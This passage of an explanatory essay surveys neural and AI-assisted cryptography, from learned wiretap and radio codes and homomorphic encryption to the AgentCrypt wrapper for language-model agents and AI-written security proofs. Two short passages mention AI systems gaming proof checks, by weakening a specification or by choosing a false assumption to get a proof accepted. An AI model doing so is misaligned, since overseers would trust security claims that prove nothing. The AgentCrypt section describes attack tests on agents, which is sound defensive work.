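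### Getting a gradient past a cipher

Gradient descent adjusts Alice's network by calculating how a slight change in each output would affect the loss. AES accepts only bits, so Alice has to round the outputs. If she rounds 0.30 to 0, raising the output to 0.31 changes nothing, and the gradient is zero. If the output passes 0.5, the bit flips and about half the bits in that block of ciphertext change unpredictably. Neither case provides a useful gradient for training the network.

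Often, though, the gradient does not have to pass through the cipher. Bob's decryption undoes Alice's encryption, so a designer can leave out both steps while training Bob. Eve can learn nothing from a good ciphertext except its length, so the designer can leave the ciphertext out of her input too. In the 2016 experiment with a public estimate, for example, Alice's network could have had one output for both Bob and Eve and another for Bob alone. After training, the designer would encrypt the second output with AES.

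The cipher's guarantee would then cover the private output, as long as that output's length never varied. The only evidence that the public output was safe would still be that trained Eves had failed to recover the secret from it. If nothing has to be public, there is nothing to learn, and Alice should encrypt everything.

This shortcut fails if Bob does not get back exactly what Alice encrypted, or if a computer has to work on the data while it is still encrypted. Researchers have found ways to handle both cases.

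### A noisy channel and a hash function

In a *wiretap channel*, Eve receives the same signal as Bob but with more noise. Alice and Bob don't need a key because Bob's reception is better. *Short Blocklength Wiretap Channel Codes via Deep Learning* (Rana and Chou, 2022) uses a neural network to correct transmission errors and a hash function to provide secrecy. In its main simulations, the signal was about eight times as powerful as the noise for Bob, but only a third as powerful for Eve.

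In one version, the network learns to turn seven bits into eight numbers and to recover the bits after noise has distorted the numbers. Its training does not account for Eve. The seven bits carry a one-bit secret message. Alice combines her message bit with six random bits to produce a seven-bit string in which the XOR of certain publicly known positions equals the message. Bob recovers all seven bits and computes the XOR of those positions.

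Eve can make the same calculation, but her errors accumulate. Suppose the XOR covers five bits and she reads each correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. She will then get the XOR right only 50.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This makes parities useful here, although gradient descent has difficulty learning them.

Rana and Chou estimated the mutual information between the secret bit and what Eve receives. The last column converts their estimates into the highest accuracy that Eve could have with that much information:

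| Numbers sent per secret bit | Bob's errors | Estimated leak | Eve's highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7,300 | 0.088 bits | 67% |
| 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.022 bits | 59% |
| 16 | 1 in 1,200 | 0.001 bits | 52% |

Without the hash function, the eight-number code leaked about 0.22 bits per message bit, ten times as much as with it. Rana and Chou also cite an earlier design that trained one network for both reliability and secrecy. It leaked 15 per cent of the message when sending 16 numbers, compared with 0.1 per cent for Rana and Chou's code. A code designed without learning leaked 0.2 per cent at the same length. The noise levels may have differed between these studies, but the results suggest that the hash function matters more for secrecy than the learning does.

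This kind of secrecy does not depend on Eve's computing power. However, Rana and Chou estimated the leak with another neural network, so the true leak may be larger. Even if the estimates are right, an Eve who is correct 52 per cent of the time has an advantage that cryptographers would not call negligible.

Eve's reception also has to be no better than Alice assumes. Rana and Chou found that it was enough to design the code for the best reception Eve might have, but Alice has to know what that is. The method could suit robots that communicate by radio, but it doesn't help agents on the internet, where an eavesdropper usually gets the same error-free bits as Bob.

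### Encrypting a learned radio signal

Conventional systems for sending pictures by radio compress the picture, encrypt the bits and add error correction. If the signal drops below a certain quality, error correction fails and the picture is lost. A neural network can instead learn to turn the picture directly into radio signals, so that more noise only makes the picture a little worse. These signals resemble the picture closely enough for Eve to decode them. Standard ciphers cannot be applied to them directly because the signals are not bits.

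Tung and Gündüz (2022), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel and Encryption Coding*, solved this with lattice-based encryption, which hides a number by adding another number to it. With invented values, it works like this:

1. Alice's network describes part of the picture by one of 16 levels between 0 and 4,092, here 511.
2. Alice adds a mask of 3,900 and takes the remainder on division by 4,093, which gives 318.
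3. Noise on the channel changes 318 to 325.
4. Bob's secret key gives him a slightly different mask, 3,890. He subtracts it and gets 528, after adding 4,093 to make the result positive.
5. The nearest level to 528 is 511.

The channel shifted the number by 7, and the encryption shifted it by 10. Because both errors add to the message, the networks can learn to tolerate them together. During training, Tung and Gündüz skip the encryption when calculating gradients, as if Bob's number were Alice's own. The networks do not depend on a particular key, so Alice and Bob can change keys without retraining.

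The system learns compression and error tolerance, but its designers specify the encryption. In most conditions its pictures were better than those from a conventional system with AES, though not when the signal was very strong. On a standard set of small images, Bob's reconstructions scored 25.95 decibels on a common measure of picture quality. An Eve network trained on noise-free ciphertexts scored 12.29, slightly worse than the 12.42 for an image filled with the average colour.

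Eve's failure is little evidence that the encryption is secure, because the trained Eve received only ciphertexts and never attempted an attack using the seed that generates Alice's random numbers. By Tung and Gündüz's own formula, the mask depends only on those random numbers and the public key. An Eve with the seed could therefore compute the mask, subtract it and read the message exactly. Tung and Gündüz nevertheless write that the scheme is secure even if Eve knows the seed.

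The seed therefore has to be secret, and Alice needs fresh random numbers for every picture. The design also requires Bob to have the seed, so he and Alice must already share a secret, and they could use AES to generate the masks. Bob could then subtract the mask Alice added, which would leave only the channel noise and keep the benefits of the learned code.

The key size is also modest. Tung and Gündüz cite an optimistic estimate that an attack would take 2⁴² seconds, or about 140,000 years. If a million machines could share the work equally, the attack would take 51 days.

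### Computing on data that stays encrypted

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on numbers that it cannot read. Suppose a clinic wants a server to add 12 and 30. The clinic adds a secret mask to each number and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. With masks of 40 and 75, the numbers become 52 and 4. The server adds these and returns 56, without learning either original number. The clinic subtracts both masks, 115 in total, to get −59, then takes the remainder again to get 42, the correct sum.

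This toy scheme can only add, but fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply, so in principle it can compute anything built from additions and multiplications. In the common lattice-based schemes, every ciphertext contains a small error that grows with each multiplication. A slow procedure called bootstrapping resets the error before it ruins the result.

Comparisons take a lot of computation because they have to be approximated by long series of additions and multiplications. A network for encrypted data may therefore square a number where an ordinary network would use ReLU. CryptoNets, a 2016 system that Abadi and Andersen cite, was an early demonstration that neural networks can make predictions on encrypted data.

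Suh, Jang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* and had a server work out how an agent should behave. The agent's owner has a private model of the environment, which specifies where each action leads and what it costs. The usual method repeatedly finds the lowest-cost action in every state, which requires comparing the actions' costs.

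Suh and colleagues avoided these comparisons by changing the problem slightly. They added a cost for departing from a default behaviour, so the best policy becomes a weighted mixture of actions instead of a single cheapest one. After a change of variables, each round of the calculation is

Z (new) = A × Z (old) + w

where Z describes how desirable each state is, and A and w come from the private model. This needs only additions and multiplications, so the server can do it all on ciphertexts. In return, every action must have a predictable result and the task must have an end state that the agent can always reach.

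They tested the method on a tiny grid world:

| States, apart from the end state | Size parameter of the encryption | Average time per round | Relative error after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 8 seconds | 0.01–0.06% |
| 7 | 128 | 32 seconds | 0.04–0.13% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 34 minutes | 0.43% |

The accuracy is excellent, but the last case takes about 28 hours to do a calculation that an ordinary computer could do almost instantly without encryption. Raising the size parameter generally makes the encryption more secure, and Suh and colleagues left the choice of practical values for later. The server computes the agent's behaviour, but people specified the encryption and the form of the calculation. With adequate parameters, neither the server nor an eavesdropper could read the model or the resulting policy.

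#### When several agents have secrets

Homomorphic encryption suits a single data owner who hires a server. If several agents each have private data, they can use *secure multi-party computation*. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines it as a joint calculation in which no party learns more about the others' inputs than the output reveals.

Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases. Each splits its number into three random shares that add up to it, again counting in remainders, and gives one share to each of the other two. Each hospital then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result. The results add up to the total, but no hospital has seen another's count. The hospitals still have to encrypt the shares in transit, since an eavesdropper on every link could combine them. With only two hospitals, each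 could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's, whatever protocol they used.

### Putting encryption around a language model

Language-model agents could call such protocols as tools, but they might call the wrong one or paste a secret into an ordinary message. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the model as if an attacker controlled everything it writes. Ordinary software around the model, called a wrapper, does the encryption and does not rely on the model's output to determine who may read what.

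In the simpler version, people first label every cell of a database with a rule about who may see it. The model decides which cell to fetch, and the fetching tool encrypts the contents before the model receives them. In one of the paper's examples, a manager, Alice, is entitled to know the salary of an employee called Aron, but the agent confuses him with Aaron and sends her Aaron's record. Only Aaron's manager has the key to decrypt it, so Aaron's salary stays secret, although Alice doesn't get her answer.

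This also keeps messages secret from the agents in the middle of a chain, which in ordinary systems can read everything they pass on. If a loan agent requests a credit score through three intermediaries, the intermediaries handle only the ciphertext.

A more powerful version lets the model read private data and calculate with it. The wrapper then encrypts the answer so that only someone entitled to see every input can read it. Without this rule, Alice, who may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, could ask for her own if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She could then learn something about Charlie's salary from which one she received. The rule prevents her from decrypting the answer because it depends on Charlie's salary. The rule would also block harmless statistics, so designers can approve particular tools, such as one that calculates an industry average,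 and apply looser rules to their results.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested agents in 914 scenarios. The agents did the right thing in 84 per cent of them, and no private data reached anyone unauthorised in any scenario. The agents were right in about 96 per cent of the scenarios that tested for ordinary mistakes, but in only about 63 per cent of those listed as attacks. When the test involved routing data along a chain of agents, they chose the right recipient less than half the time.

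The perfect privacy score is less informative than it seems. If the wrapper works and the labels are right, the score follows from the design, so the tests mainly check for programming errors. The more important question is what the guarantee leaves out:

- Somebody has to label the data correctly. If a label is missing, the system stops, but it cannot detect a wrong one.
- The model still decides which data to fetch and which tool to use, so an attacker can make it useless.
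- An authorised reader learns the result of a calculation, which may reveal something about the inputs.
- The length and timing of an answer can still leak, especially in the second version, where the model reads the secrets and they can influence what it does.

Free text, such as a doctor's notes, is harder to label than a salary column. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that language models could label it in advance. The guarantee would again depend on a model labelling correctly, but people could check the labels before any agent used them.

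### Designing ciphers together with proofs

As an alternative to training or hand design, a computer can search for a cipher and prove it secure. Barthe, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2013) did this with a tool called ZooCrypt, described in *Fully Automated Analysis of Padding-Based Encryption in the Computational Model*. The tool works with public-key schemes built from hash functions and *trapdoor permutations*, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse.

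Such a tool has to distinguish between candidates like the following two. In both, Alice picks a random number r and sends f(r), where f is a trapdoor permutation that only Bob can reverse.

- In the first, she also sends the message XORed with r. Eve can break this in the two-message game. She XORs the second part with one of her two messages, which gives r if that was the message Alice encrypted. Then she applies f and checks whether the result matches the first part.
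- In the second, Alice XORs the message with a hash of r instead. Eve's check no longer works, because she cannot get from the hash back to r. If the hash behaves like a random function, she can learn something about the mask only by finding r, which would mean reversing f.

According to *CryptoSolve* (2022), ZooCrypt first looks for an attack on a candidate scheme and, if it finds none, searches for a proof of security. *Deciding Indistinguishability* (2018) reports that ZooCrypt finds one or the other for more than 80 per cent of small schemes, even when attackers can also request decryptions. It does not determine whether the remaining schemes are secure.

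A ZooCrypt proof holds against every feasible eavesdropper, as long as the trapdoor permutation is hard to reverse and the hash function behaves like a random one. ZooCrypt only rearranges building blocks that people supply, so it cannot discover a new one-way function. CryptoSolve lists later tools that generate and verify other kinds of cryptographic schemes in a similar way.

#### What AI systems have done so far

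Language models can search much more widely, and a proof checker can catch their mistakes. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write security proofs in the proof checker EasyCrypt. A person describes the scheme, the definition of security and the assumptions. One agent then breaks the theorem into smaller claims, and other agents try to prove them, checking each step with EasyCrypt. If they get stuck, the first agent divides the theorem differently.

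The system proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used method of authenticated encryption, in about five hours. Ma and colleagues estimate that the first experts to do this needed a few months. The proof for MEE-CBC, an older method, took two hours instead of a few weeks. These are new proofs for existing designs, and experts had already shown that such proofs were possible.

Models do less well without so much support. In *Scratchy*, Ren, Li and Zhang (2026) gave four models ten short EasyCrypt proofs to complete. They succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts with the best text prompt, and in 25 of 40 when they also received a diagram of how the parts of the proof fit together.

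Other systems work on encryption software. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used AI to prove that existing code meets its specification. Their system rejects any proof that weakens the specification or adds an unproved assumption, since a model could otherwise get a proof accepted by changing the claim.

The clearest case of an AI system designing a new cipher comes from quantum cryptography. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) wanted an encryption method whose ciphertexts nobody can usefully copy. In the definition they use, an attacker splits a ciphertext between two people who cannot communicate, and both then receive the key. The method is secure if the two have almost no better chance of both reading the message than by guessing.

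People asked the question, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found both the construction and the proof, in separate conversations with different authors. To encrypt one bit with n qubits (quantum bits), it needs a key of about 2n ordinary bits. The chance that both people read the bit correctly is at most

1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 qubits, this is 50.05 per cent. AI models also helped write a computer-checked version of the proof. It covers security and correctness, but not the claim that encryption and decryption are efficient.

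The result relies on quantum mechanics and needs no hardness assumption. It is also relevant to an eavesdropper who records traffic today and hopes to get the key later, because she could not keep a useful copy and still let Bob read the message. But Alice and Bob would need quantum hardware, so today's software agents cannot use it.

#### A proof checker in place of Eve

These systems suggest a different training loop, in which an AI system proposes a cipher with a proof of its security and a proof checker replaces Eve. The checker gives no gradient, but a language model can use its error messages to revise the proposal. The checker's acceptance would be much stronger evidence that the cipher is secure than a trained Eve's failure to break it.

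Designers could already use this approach to adapt a protocol to a particular team of agents, for example by proving that intermediaries learn nothing from the messages they relay. They would still have to define correctly what counts as a leak. They should also fix the list of permitted assumptions in advance, because a system rewarded for finding proofs might choose a false assumption that makes the proof easy. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that AI puts the hardness assumptions themselves in doubt, and a proof checker cannot test those.
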